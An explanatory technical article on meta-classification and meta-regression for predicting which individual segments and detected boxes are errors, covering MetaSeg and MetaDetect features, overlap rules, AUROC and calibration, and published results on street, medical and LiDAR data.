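# Predicting errors in individual object detections and segmented regions

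## Predicted boxes, predicted segments and what counts as an error

An object detector draws rectangular boxes around the objects in an image and names a class for each box, such as car or person. A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, which divides the image into regions such as road, sky and person. Both kinds of network make mistakes. A detector may put a box around a shadow, cover only half of a car, or miss a cyclist. During development, engineers find such mistakes by comparing the output with the ground truth, a human annotation of the same image. Once the network runs in a vehicle or a hospital, there is no ground truth to show which predictions are wrong.

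Error prediction means trying to identify, without ground truth, which individual boxes or regions are wrong. The usual approach leaves the original network unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model on annotated images to recognise the circumstances in which the first makes errors. To judge how well this works, we need to know what the first network computes before its final predictions and which predictions researchers count as errors. The definition of an error is the less obvious of the two, because work on boxes and work on segments use the same words for different things.

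### What the networks compute

A segmentation network ends in a softmax layer, a function that turns raw numbers into probabilities that sum to one. For each pixel $z$ the network outputs a probability $f_z(y)$ for every class $y$, and the predicted class is the most probable one:

$$\hat{y}_z = \arg\max_y f_z(y)$$

A pixel with probability 0.55 for road and 0.40 for pavement is labelled road, and the finished map doesn't show how close the two probabilities were. The probabilities are still available, and error predictors for segments use them to compute dispersion measures, such as entropy, which express how spread out a pixel's probabilities are.

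Decisions such as when to brake usually depend on whole objects rather than single pixels. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation*, therefore treat each connected region of one predicted class, called a segment, as one instance. Segments only approximate objects. Two parked cars whose outlines touch form one segment, and a lamp post in front of a car can split the car into two. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction Error Meta Classification in Semantic Segmentation*, ran a strong segmentation network on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They obtained 45,194 segments, or about 90 per image, even after excluding those too thin to have an interior.

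In the notation of *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020), a detector first computes a fixed number $N$ of candidate boxes. Each candidate has four coordinates, a score $s$ between 0 and 1 that roughly indicates how likely the box is to contain an object, and a probability for each class. The detector then discards every candidate with a score below a threshold $t$. Many of the remaining boxes cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression (NMS) then removes duplicates. It moves the highest-scoring box to the output, deletes all other boxes of the same class that overlap it strongly, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until none are left.

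The detector therefore outputs only a small fraction of the boxes it computes. Zhou and Jia (2026), in *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors*, kept up to 1,000 person candidates per image with scores as low as 0.005, whereas the detector's normal output starts at 0.4. They point out that some of the discarded boxes locate real people. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, write that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS to remove duplicates, while their own model and the transformer-based DETR family learn to produce one box per object directly. This difference matters for error prediction because some of the most useful box features come from the duplicates that NMS removes.

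### Overlap, and two meanings of "false positive"

The standard measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area that a prediction $P$ and the ground truth $G$ share, divided by the area that either one covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

For example, a car's annotated box might be 100 pixels wide and 60 high, and the detector might draw a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. Each box covers 6,000 pixels. They share 80 × 60 = 4,800 pixels and together cover 6,000 + 6,000 − 4,800 = 7,200, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels too far to the right, the shared area falls to 3,600 and the union grows to 8,400. The IoU is then 0.43, although the box still covers 60% of the annotated one. Researchers in medical imaging prefer the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 0.80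 for the first predicted box and 0.60 for the second. For a segment, $G$ is the union of all annotated regions of the segment's class that the segment touches.

Work on segments usually counts a predicted segment as a false positive only if it has no overlap with its own class in the ground truth. Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues use this definition, and define a false negative as an annotated segment that has no overlap with its own class in the prediction. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still use this rule in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, and state that it does not count a badly drawn region with some overlap as a failure. For boxes, the usual threshold is an IoU of 0.5. Schubert and colleagues count a box as a true positive if its IoU with an object of its class is at least that high, and as a false positive otherwise.

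The gap between the rules is large, as a few invented cases show.

| Prediction | IoU with its own class | Zero-overlap rule | IoU 0.5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 20 pixels off | 0.67 | correct | correct |
| Car, 40 pixels off | 0.43 | correct | false positive |
| A 50-pixel scrap inside a person of 5,000 pixels | 0.01 | correct | false positive |
| A person-sized region of 5,000 pixels that shares 100 with a real person of 5,100 | 0.01 | correct | false positive |
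| A bus predicted as a truck | 0 | false positive | false positive |

Neither rule is better in every case. Every pixel in the small segment in the third row is correct, while nearly all of the region in the fourth row is wrong, yet both have an IoU of 0.01. The zero-overlap rule identifies predictions of things that are not there at all, but it is lenient towards large segments, which almost always touch something of their class. Medical researchers often judge a prediction as a whole. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) counts a segmentation as failed when its Dice is below 0.50, which corresponds to an IoU of one third, and repeats the test with cut-offs from 0.30 to 0.70. Stricter cut-offs made failures harder to recognise because moderately good outlines then counted as failures. Detection rates under different rules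 are therefore not comparable.

Studies differ on whether a duplicate box counts as an error. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing detectors, matches each real object to at most one detection and counts any further box on the same object as a false positive. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) requires only that a box reach an IoU of 0.5 with some object of its class, so a second box on the same car passes. Zhou and Jia use both rules in one study, accepting several good boxes around one person in their training labels but only one in their final count.

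All of these rules compare a prediction only with objects of the same class, so one mistake can count as two errors. If a detector draws a perfect box around a bus but labels it a truck, the box is a false positive because no truck is there, and the bus is a false negative because no box of class bus matches it. Bolya and colleagues note that a box in the wrong place can also cause two errors. The car box that was 40 pixels off is a false positive, and the car itself counts as missed unless another box fits it. Their scheme sorts errors into six types: wrong class, poor location, both at once, duplicate, background (a box on nothing), and missed object. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) explains that a false negative can come from any of the first three types as well as from a true miss.

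If a network labels a bus as a truck, following up an alarm on the "truck" box exposes the wrong label and also recovers the bus. Missed objects are harder for error prediction because an object the network missed completely has no box or segment of its own to flag.

"False positive" always means false according to the annotation. Schubert and colleagues show boxes that have an IoU of zero but plainly contain an object of the right class that the annotators left out. For this reason, Zhou and Jia use the term "unmatched predictions" instead.

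### One verdict per object

The field has two tasks. Meta-classification uses features of a predicted box or segment to predict whether it is a true or a false positive. Meta-regression uses the same kind of features to predict its IoU. The second model, called the meta-model, learns from a table with one row per predicted object. The columns hold features that can be computed without ground truth, such as size or average entropy, and the training target is the true IoU from annotated images. After training, the meta-model needs only the features. Rottmann, Colling and colleagues took the term "meta-classification" from earlier work on committees of classifiers, where it meant learning how much weight to give each member's vote.

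The idea behind it goes back to image classification, where a network gives one label to each picture. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how well a trained classifier's highest softmax probability separated its right answers from its wrong ones on test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time. But the wrong answers still had an average probability of 80%, so the probability was good for ranking answers by risk but misleading when read on its own.

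Rottmann, Colling and colleagues extended error prediction to segments in 2018, and Schubert and colleagues extended it to boxes in 2020. The softmax maximum remains the standard baseline, and newer measures sometimes beat it only by a small margin. In *Semantic Prism* (2026), which covers 406 street scenes in fog, rain, snow and at night, a newer measure scored 0.908 at separating errors from correct predictions, compared with 0.890 for the softmax maximum on the same predictions.

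Classification has one answer per image, so one confidence value is enough. A street scene has 90 segments, and a single value cannot show which of them are wrong. *MetaErr* (2026) trains a meta-model to predict one IoU for a whole segmented image. A predicted IoU of 0.8 could result from a slightly ragged treeline or a falsely detected pedestrian in the lane. An engineer could use the estimate to choose which images to inspect, but it would be useless to a braking system. This limitation matters much less where an image normally contains a single object of interest, such as one polyp in an endoscopy frame, because the estimate for the mask then applies to that object.

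### How to read the scores

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen error is ranked as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct prediction. It was 93% in the CIFAR-10 example. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a meta-model ranks one false box as more suspect than three of four correct boxes, its AUROC is 0.75.

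Researchers prefer AUROC to plain accuracy because accuracy depends on the **base rate**, the share of predictions that are errors. Of the 45,194 Cityscapes segments, 11,331 were false positives, so a meta-model that labels every segment correct has an accuracy of 74.93% without detecting a single error. The base rate depends on the network as well as the images. With a weaker network on the same 500 scenes, 42% of the segments were false positives, and labelling every segment correct gave an accuracy of only 58.19%. On brain scans, Rottmann, Colling and colleagues reached an accuracy of 89.39%, barely above the 88.30% from labelling every segment correct, but their AUROC was 0.92.

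AUROC can also be misleading when errors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 boxes are wrong, an alarm that catches 9 of them and goes off on only 5% of the correct boxes ranks the boxes very well, yet about 50 of its 59 alarms are false. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are genuine. For errors on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, this area was 43%, against 5% for random guessing. That is a much less impressive result than the AUROC of 93%.

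**R²** measures the quality of meta-regression as the share of the variance in true IoU that the estimates explain. A model that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If four boxes have true IoUs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the estimates are 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, then R² is 0.9. R² depends on how varied the boxes are, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the score threshold used to select them. For one detector on the KITTI driving images, Schubert and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.45 with the threshold at 0.5, and 0.78 with the threshold at 0.1. Much of that rise probably comes from the extra low-scoring boxes, many of them clearly bad, which widen the range of true IoUs and are easy to assess.

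**Calibration** is the agreement between a detector's scores and how often its boxes are right. In a calibrated detector, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 are right. Calibration is independent of ranking. A detector that gives every box 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to find the bad boxes. Halving all the scores of a good ranker ruins its calibration without changing its AUROC. Schubert and colleagues make the related point that most recalibration methods correct a detector's scores on average, which does not determine whether a particular box is right.

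In practice, too, one of the two properties can improve without the other. Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, built an estimator that predicts the type and probability of error for each box, then gave it the detector's internal features as well as the detector's outputs. The estimator became better at picking out erroneous boxes in 15 of 16 experimental conditions. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, improved in only 4, and a direct measure of calibration error improved in 3. The extra features are therefore useful for choosing which boxes to inspect, but someone who wants to multiply the probability of an error by the harm it would cause would have to recalibrate first or leave the features out.

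## Predicting which segments are false positives

A "person" segment on an empty pavement is a false positive under the zero-overlap rule. MetaSeg (Rottmann and colleagues, 2018) is the standard method for finding such segments without annotations. It uses a segmentation network's probability map to summarise each predicted segment in a few dozen numbers. A small statistical model then uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the segment is real. Later work kept this overall design but replaced its components.

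### From a probability map to one row per segment

The segmentation network gives every pixel $z$ a probability $f_z(y)$ for each of $q$ classes. MetaSeg condenses these into two dispersion measures. The first is entropy, divided by $\log q$ so that it lies between 0 and 1:

$$E_z = -\frac{1}{\log q} \sum_{y} f_z(y) \log f_z(y)$$

The second, the probability margin, compares only the two most probable classes:

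$$D_z = 1 - f_z(\hat{y}_z) + \max_{y \neq \hat{y}_z} f_z(y)$$

Entropy and margin are both 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when all classes are equally likely. Despite its name, a high margin means high uncertainty, because the formula subtracts the gap between the top two classes' probabilities from 1. Between these extremes, the two measures can differ greatly. If a pixel's probability is split evenly between road and pavement, two of the 19 Cityscapes classes, its margin is 1 but its entropy is only $\log 2 / \log 19 = 0.24$.

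MetaSeg then divides each segment $k$ into an interior and a boundary. A pixel belongs to the interior $k_{in}$ if all eight of its neighbours are also in the segment, and the remaining pixels form the boundary $k_{bd}$. Let $S$, $S_{in}$ and $S_{bd}$ be the numbers of pixels in the segment, its interior and its boundary. MetaSeg averages the margin over each of the three areas:

$$\bar{D} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{z \in k} D_z, \qquad \bar{D}_{in} = \frac{1}{S_{in}}\sum_{z \in k_{in}} D_z, \qquad \bar{D}_{bd} = \frac{1}{S_{bd}}\sum_{z \in k_{bd}} D_z$$

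MetaSeg does the same for entropy. The ratios $\tilde{S} = S/S_{bd}$ and $\tilde{S}_{in} = S_{in}/S_{bd}$ describe the segment's shape. They are high for a large, compact segment and low for a small, thin or ragged one. The second ratio is always the first minus 1, so a linear model gains nothing from having both. MetaSeg also multiplies the average dispersion of the whole segment by $\tilde{S}$ and that of the interior by $\tilde{S}_{in}$. This makes 15 features: five sizes and ratios, five values from the margin and five from entropy. MetaSeg adds the segment's average probability for each class to these.

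In an invented example, a network with three classes predicts a "person" segment 5 pixels wide and 4 high. Of its 20 pixels, 3 × 2 = 6 are interior and 14 are boundary, so $\tilde{S}$ = 20/14 = 1.43 and $\tilde{S}_{in}$ = 6/14 = 0.43. Every interior pixel has class probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and every boundary pixel has 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The margin is then 1 − 0.90 + 0.06 = 0.16 in the interior, 1 − 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 on the boundary, and (6 × 0.16 + 14 × 0.90)/20 = 0.68 on average over the segment. The corresponding entropy values are 0.36, 0.86 and 0.71. Multiplying the average margin by the matching size ratio gives 0.68 × 1.43 = 0.97 for the whole segment and 0.16 × 0.43 = 0.07 for the interior. The average probability of "person" over the segment is 0.62.

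The average of 0.68 looks worrying, although the network's confidence is fairly high in the segment's interior. Comparing this segment with two larger invented ones shows why MetaSeg treats the interior and boundary separately.

| Segment | Interior / boundary pixels | $\tilde{S}$ | Margin, interior | Margin, boundary | Margin, whole segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 4, confident interior | 6 / 14 | 1.4 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
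| 50 × 40, confident interior | 1,824 / 176 | 11.4 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 50 × 40, doubtful interior | 1,824 / 176 | 11.4 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Probabilities are usually spread out along a segment's outline, where one class meets another, whether the segment is right or wrong. A small segment is mostly outline, so its overall average uncertainty is high simply because of its size. In the table, the small segment and the large doubtful one have the same overall average, and only the interior value distinguishes them. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in cancer scans, with uncertainty mainly at the edge of correctly detected lesions but throughout falsely detected ones.

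A segment without interior pixels has no interior average, so Rottmann and colleagues left such segments out. Rottmann and Schubert (2019) report in *Uncertainty Measures and Prediction Quality Rating for the Semantic Segmentation* that the weaker of the two networks in the original study predicted 53,424 segments on the 500 Cityscapes validation scenes, and that 42,261 of them had an interior. MetaSeg therefore gave no estimate for about a fifth of the segments. Most of these are probably unimportant slivers, but an object such as a distant lamp post can also be two pixels wide and so have no interior.

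### The logistic model

The meta-model is a logistic regression. It rescales every feature to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, computes a weighted sum $w^T x$ of a segment's features $x$, and uses the logistic function $\tau(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ to turn the sum into the probability that the segment overlaps a real object of its class. A sum of 1.2 gives a probability of 0.77. A sum of −0.4 gives 0.40, which is below the default threshold of 0.5, so the model would flag that segment as a false positive.

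Training chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy plus a penalty, where $y_i$ is 1 if training segment $i$ has some overlap with its class and 0 if it has none:

$$\min_w \sum_i \Big[ -y_i \log \tau(w^T x_i) - (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\tau(w^T x_i)\big) \Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

(This is the standard form. The formula printed in the 2018 paper has the last logarithm in the wrong place.) The LASSO penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to exactly zero. Lowering $\lambda$ brings features into the model one after another, roughly in order of usefulness. For the stronger network, the first feature to enter was the average margin of the interior, which alone did better than mean entropy over the whole segment. The next clear gain came with the average margin of the boundary and the class.

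The annotated images for this step should not come from the segmentation network's own training set. As Colling, Rottmann and colleagues (2021) point out in *False Positive Detection and Prediction Quality Estimation for LiDAR Point Cloud Segmentation*, a network tends to overfit its training images, which distorts the dispersion measures. Rottmann and colleagues therefore used the Cityscapes validation images, randomly split the data into halves for training and testing the meta-model, and averaged the results over ten such splits. A linear regression on the same features can predict the IoU instead.

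### The tests on street scenes and brain scans

The original results are from 2018 and cover networks of that time. On Cityscapes, both networks were versions of DeepLabv3+. The stronger one had a mean IoU of 79.7% over all classes, and the weaker one, designed for mobile devices, had 61.9%. The brain scans were MRI images of tumours from BraTS2017. One network processed them as flat slices and the other as three-dimensional blocks.

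| Test | Segments | False positives | AUROC, mean entropy alone | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, stronger network | 45,194 | 11,331 (25%) | 77.9% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes, weaker network | 42,261 | 17,671 (42%) | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Brain scans, 2D network | 22,242 | 2,603 (12%) | 86.7% | 91.9% |
| Brain scans, 3D network | 24,397 | 3,331 (14%) | 86.7% | 91.6% |

On the street scenes, the full set of features gained ten percentage points over mean entropy. Accuracy rose less. With the stronger network, the full set reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for mean entropy and 74.9% for labelling every segment as correct.

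At the default threshold, the model caught 6,851 of the stronger network's 11,331 false positives, or 60%, which seems low for an AUROC of 87.7%. Its accuracy of 81.9% implies about 8,200 wrong decisions in total. Since 4,480 of these were missed false positives, the other 3,700 or so must have been real segments that the model flagged as false positives. These make up 11% of the real segments, and roughly two out of three flags were correct.

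The two figures are compatible because AUROC measures only the ranking, while the catch rate also depends on the threshold. A logistic model combines the evidence from a segment's features with the base rate of false positives. Suppose a segment's features are twice as common among false positives as among real segments. The stronger network produced one false positive for every three real segments, so the odds that this segment is false are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, a probability of 40%, and the model does not flag it. The weaker network produced about 0.72 false positives for each real segment, so the same features give odds of 1.44, a probability of 59%, and the model flags the segment.

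The results fit this explanation. The model caught 14,976 of the weaker network's 17,671 false positives, or 85%, although its AUROC was slightly lower. By the same calculation, it also wrongly flagged about 6,200 real segments, a quarter of the total. Lowering the threshold for the stronger network would catch more of its false positives without any retraining, but would also cause more false alarms. Some methods for finding missed objects rely on this adjustable filter. They deliberately make the network over-sensitive, then use MetaSeg to remove the spurious segments.

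On the brain scans, the full set of features gained only five points over mean entropy, because mean entropy was already a good predictor. Its correlation with a segment's IoU was −0.88 for the 2D network, compared with −0.70 on the street scenes. The number of classes may explain part of the difference. BraTS2017 has four classes including the background, so an even split between two of them gives an entropy of 0.5, but only 0.24 with 19 classes. The probability margin, which fully reflects such splits, had a correlation of −0.85 on Cityscapes.

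### How much comes from size and shape

Rottmann and Schubert tested groups of features separately, again with the weaker network, and found that much of MetaSeg's performance does not depend on uncertainty measures. The five size and shape features alone reached an AUROC of 84.4%, while mean entropy alone reached 77.7%. All the entropy features together reached 84.7% and all the margin features 85.1%, but both groups include features multiplied by the size-to-boundary ratio, so they also contain shape information. All 61 features together reached 87.4%.

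They also built a feature set by repeatedly adding the feature that improved accuracy most. The first was $\tilde{S}$, the ratio of size to boundary, which gave an accuracy of 77.3% on its own. Seven features gave 79.2% and all 61 gave 79.6%. Six of the next ten features added were average class probabilities, although these had an AUROC of only 64.7% on their own.

Many false positives in these tests were small or ragged, and the meta-model could recognise them largely by their shape. This is useful for cleaning up a segmentation but less reassuring for safety, because the most dangerous false positives are large and compact, such as a whole car predicted on an empty road, and their shape doesn't help identify them. A high overall AUROC could hide poor results on these segments, since they are few compared with the small or ragged ones. The meta-model would also tend to wrongly flag small,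 distant real objects as false positives.

Shape mattered less for the stronger network. The correlation between $\tilde{S}$ and IoU was 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the weaker one, and LASSO selected the interior margin first. This suggests that better networks make fewer errors that shape alone can reveal, although two networks are not much evidence.

### Nested crops

The first extension was aimed at distant objects, which tend to be small and near the centre of the image in driving scenes. Rottmann and Schubert cut 15 nested crops from each image, trimming 10 more pixels from the top and bottom and 20 more from each side every time, and enlarged them to the original size of 2048 × 1024. The innermost crop magnifies the centre about 1.4 times. They ran the network on the original image and the 15 crops, scaled the outputs back and blended them. Because a segmentation network has filters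 of fixed size, its output changes with magnification. The variance of the dispersion measures across the crops is therefore another sign of uncertainty.

The AUROC was 85.2% with the 2018 features and 87.4% with the enlarged set. Only 0.3 points of this gain depended on the variances. The new features also included the position of the segment's centre in the image and a third dispersion measure, the variation ratio, which is 1 minus the highest class probability.

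Averaging over the crops also improved the segmentation directly. Before the meta-model was applied, it cut the number of false-positive segments by 18%, from 17,671 to 14,457, while the number of real ones hardly changed (24,590 before and 24,354 after). The AUROC figures with and without crops therefore refer to different sets of segments and can't be compared directly with the 2018 results. The method requires 16 network runs per image, which a processor can carry out in parallel if it has the capacity.

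### Segments tracked over video

False segments often appear in one frame and vanish in the next. In *Time-Dynamic Estimates of the Reliability of Deep Semantic Segmentation Networks*, Maag, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2019) therefore gave the meta-model each segment's features from the current frame and up to ten earlier ones. Their tracker follows segments between frames using only the predicted segments. It shifts each segment by the distance its centre moved between the previous two frames, then matches it with a segment of the same class in the new frame if the two overlap enough. If a segment disappears for a few frames, the tracker fits a straight line through its earlier positions and looks for it near the predicted position.

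Maag and colleagues tested this on VIPER, a set of computer-game videos with every frame labeled, and KITTI, a set of real driving videos from Karlsruhe. The best AUROC was 86.0% on VIPER and 88.7% on KITTI, compared with 74.0% and 75.8% for mean entropy. Only 142 of the 12,223 KITTI frames had labels, and these yielded 4,877 usable segments.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the history. Maag and colleagues report a total gain of 5.0 points on KITTI over a linear model with single frames. But their logistic model trained on real labels reached its best AUROC, 85.1%, with a single frame, so earlier frames did not help it. A small neural network did best with ten frames. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the previous ones, scored highest but benefited less from the history than the neural network did. All the models overfitted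 as the history grew longer, which is unsurprising with so few labelled segments. Small segments also have little history. On VIPER, the average segment lasted 4.4 frames, and only those with at least 1,000 interior pixels lasted about 20.

Because few KITTI frames were labelled, Maag and colleagues ran a stronger segmentation network on the unlabelled frames and treated its output as ground truth. A gradient boosting model trained only on these substitute labels, and tested on real ones, reached an AUROC of 86.4%, compared with 88.7% when trained on about 3,400 segments labelled from human annotation. The stronger network's mean IoU on the labelled frames was only 64.5%, compared with 50.5% for the network under assessment. A developer with no labels for a new city could therefore train a usable meta-model with the output of a slower, better network, but would still need some real labels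 to check it. Adding the substitute labels to the real ones lowered the AUROC of gradient boosting from 88.7% to 87.1%. One likely reason is that when both networks make the same mistake, the training data marks the segment as correct.

### Laser scans

Many test vehicles carry a LiDAR sensor, which measures distances with rotating laser beams and produces a cloud of points instead of an image. Networks for this data assign a class to each point. To define segments, Colling and colleagues project the points onto a panoramic image (4,500 by 64 pixels for one sensor) and fill the gaps with values from neighbouring pixels. They can then form connected regions with an interior and a boundary as before, but they count only pixels with a real laser point when computing the overlap with the ground truth.

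The method uses MetaSeg's features and adds the variance of each dispersion measure alongside its mean, the position, distance and reflected intensity of the points, and the share of each class among the pixels around the segment. With 19 classes, this gives 124 features. The meta-model is a form of gradient boosting. Leaving out segments with fewer than 10 points reduced the number of segments per network from about 3.4 million to 450,000 but kept 99% of the points.

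The AUROC was between 90.6% and 91.2% for three segmentation networks on SemanticKITTI, a labelled set of laser scans, and 90.1% for one of those networks on nuScenes, which has scans from Boston and Singapore. The area under the precision-recall curve differed much more. It was 74% in the best case on SemanticKITTI and 50% on nuScenes. About 21% of the segments were false positives in that SemanticKITTI case and only 10% on nuScenes, so on nuScenes a similar ranking produced many more false alarms for each error caught.

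Most of the added information made little difference. Removing the features for position, distance and intensity lowered the AUROC by less than one point in every test. Colling and colleagues also added uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout, a technique that runs a network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The 2018 paper had predicted that this would improve MetaSeg, but the AUROC rose only from 91.16% to 91.17%, so at least in this test, the repeated runs added almost nothing to the features from a single run.

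The estimated probabilities were also well calibrated. When Colling and colleagues grouped the segments by predicted probability, the predicted and observed frequencies differed by an average of 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, though the largest gap for any group was 5 to 11 points.

### Stronger meta-models

Three experiments allow a comparison between the logistic model and a more flexible one with the same kind of features.

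| Test | AUROC, logistic model | AUROC, best alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes with 16 crops | 87.4% | 89.9% (neural network) | 2.5 |
| VIPER video | 83.4% | 86.0% (gradient boosting) | 2.6 |
| KITTI video | 85.1% | 88.7% (gradient boosting) | 3.6 |

Replacing the meta-model thus improved results at least as much as adding the crops and their extra features, and it requires no additional runs of the segmentation network. A plausible reason is that a logistic model adds up the effects of individual features. It can learn that thin segments are more likely to be false positives and that segments predicted as poles are often correct, but it cannot learn that thinness is normal for a pole and a sign of error for a car. Trees and neural networks can represent such combinations.

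Flexible models also overfit more easily. In the 2018 study, the logistic model's AUROC was 87.7% on both the training and test data. The boosted model for laser scans scored about 97% on its training data and about 91% on new data from SemanticKITTI. Neighbouring scans are nearly identical at ten scans per second, so testing on neighbours of the training scans would have hidden much of this gap. Colling and colleagues avoided this by dividing the recording into separate stretches and never using the same stretch for both training and testing. Maag and colleagues describe a random split of their data, which may have placed nearly identical segments from neighbouring frames on both sides. If so, the VIPER results in particular are somewhat too favourable.

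### Which pixel-level measures help

MetaSeg accepts any map of pixel uncertainty, so a better uncertainty measure should directly improve its results. Early evidence suggested that a large gain was unlikely. In Rottmann and Schubert's test, the feature groups based on entropy, variation ratio and margin scored within half a point of one another.

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026) calculated 11 uncertainty measures on Cityscapes and VIPER using Mask2Former, a newer, transformer-based segmentation network. They tested three image encoders and 39 ways of producing predictions, including Monte Carlo dropout, earlier video frames and altered copies of the image. Their main results on failure detection use the best-scoring measure in each case, so they don't show which measure to choose. The benefit of repeated predictions varied with the dataset and the encoder, and no combination of the two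 gave a consistent improvement over a single run. Altered copies, such as mirrored images, were simple and effective in many cases. Sometimes a single run was good enough or better, especially in panoptic segmentation, where the network must also separate neighbouring objects of the same class. Smith and Ferrie ranked whole images by their likelihood of error, so their results apply only indirectly to single segments.

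How pixel values are combined may matter more than which measure is used. *Better than Average* (2026) reports that aggregating segmentation uncertainty in ways that consider where the uncertain pixels lie improves performance in downstream tasks. MetaSeg also takes location into account by averaging the interior and boundary separately. These separate averages contributed to a ten-point gain over mean entropy in the 2018 street-scene tests, where the groups of dispersion features differed by only half a point.

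Another option is to learn the pixel measure. *UA-Net* (Lucke, Krajewska-Travar and colleagues, 2026) segments microscope images of nuclear fuel particles with one network and trains a second to produce an uncertainty map from the first network's class probabilities. The training target for a correctly labelled pixel is the probability of the true class, and for a wrongly labelled pixel it is that probability minus 1. A correct pixel with a probability of 0.55 for its true class has the target 0.55, and a wrong one with 0.40 for its true class has −0.60. These targets are far apart, although the two pixels would have almost the same entropy. The second network caught 93.5% of the misclassified pixels and correctly passed 91.8% of the others. These figures are for pixels in images with a fixed layout of concentric layers, so they do not show whether the map would help to reject whole segments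 in a street scene.

None of these measures helps much with objects that the network missed. In the PET/CT study, uncertainty separated false positives from correct predictions significantly better than it revealed missed lesions. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tests entropy and the disagreement among five models as warnings of badly segmented organs and other structures in CT and MRI scans. It computes its warning score from the predicted region, so entirely missed structures get no score. The study left them out of the AUROC and reported them separately as undetectable failures.

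## Predicting which detected boxes are false positives

MetaSeg can separate a segment's confident interior from its uncertain outline because every pixel has its own class probabilities. A detected box has only one score and one list of class probabilities, so a box around a car and a box around a car-shaped shadow may have identical values. A meta-model for boxes therefore needs evidence from other stages of the detector. The most obvious source is the duplicate boxes that NMS discards.

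Entropy is a reasonable first guess for segments but is unreliable for boxes. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues tested it with YOLOv3, an older but widely used detector, in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (2023). On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the entropy of a box's class probabilities had an AUROC of 76.5%, compared with 83.0% for the detector's score. A meta-model with all 80 class probabilities as features only matched the score. On Pascal VOC, a similar collection with 20 classes, the same kind of meta-model beat the score by three points. Class probabilities mainly describe what kind of object a box contains, and YOLOv3 estimates separately whether it contains an object at all.

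### Features from the deleted duplicates

MetaDetect groups each final box with the candidates that NMS removed in its favour. A detector like YOLOv3 searches for objects from many overlapping starting positions. If the image contains a real car, several of these positions usually produce roughly the same box. Schubert and colleagues reasoned that a box is more likely to be a true positive if NMS removed many candidates in its favour. They also measured how well the removed candidates agree with the final box.

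| Group | Features | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Support | number of candidates, including the final box | 1 |
| Detector output | four coordinates, score, probability of each of $C$ classes | 5 + $C$ |
| Size | area and circumference | 2 |
| Best displaced candidate | its IoU with the final box | 1 |
| Spread | minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, score, area and circumference over the group | 28 |
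| Agreement | the same four statistics for the IoU between the final box and the displaced candidates | 4 |
| Shape | area divided by the circumference, and by each of the four statistics of the circumference | 5 |

This makes 46 + $C$ features, or 126 on COCO. The detector already computes all the necessary values, so MetaDetect doesn't have to run it again.

In an invented example, a detector with a score threshold of 0.1 draws two car boxes, A and B, each 100 pixels wide and 60 high with a score of 0.60. Box A displaced three candidates of the same size: one 5 pixels to its left with a score of 0.50, one 5 pixels to its right with a score of 0.55, and one 10 pixels to its right with a score of 0.35. Box B displaced one candidate, 30 pixels to its right, with a score of 0.15.

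| Feature | Box A | Box B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Area | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Number of candidates | 4 | 2 |
| IoU with the best displaced candidate | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Mean IoU with displaced candidates | 0.88 | 0.54 |
| Standard deviation of the left edge | 5.6 pixels | 15 pixels |
| Mean score of the group | 0.50 | 0.38 |

MetaDetect feeds these features to gradient boosting. Suppose the decision trees that test the score add 0.4 for both boxes. The trees that test the number of candidates add 0.8 for A and subtract 0.7 for B, and the trees that test the left edge's position add 0.5 for A and subtract 0.6 for B. The totals are 1.7 for A and −0.9 for B, which the logistic function converts to probabilities of 85% and 29%. A filter that uses only the score would keep both boxes or reject both.

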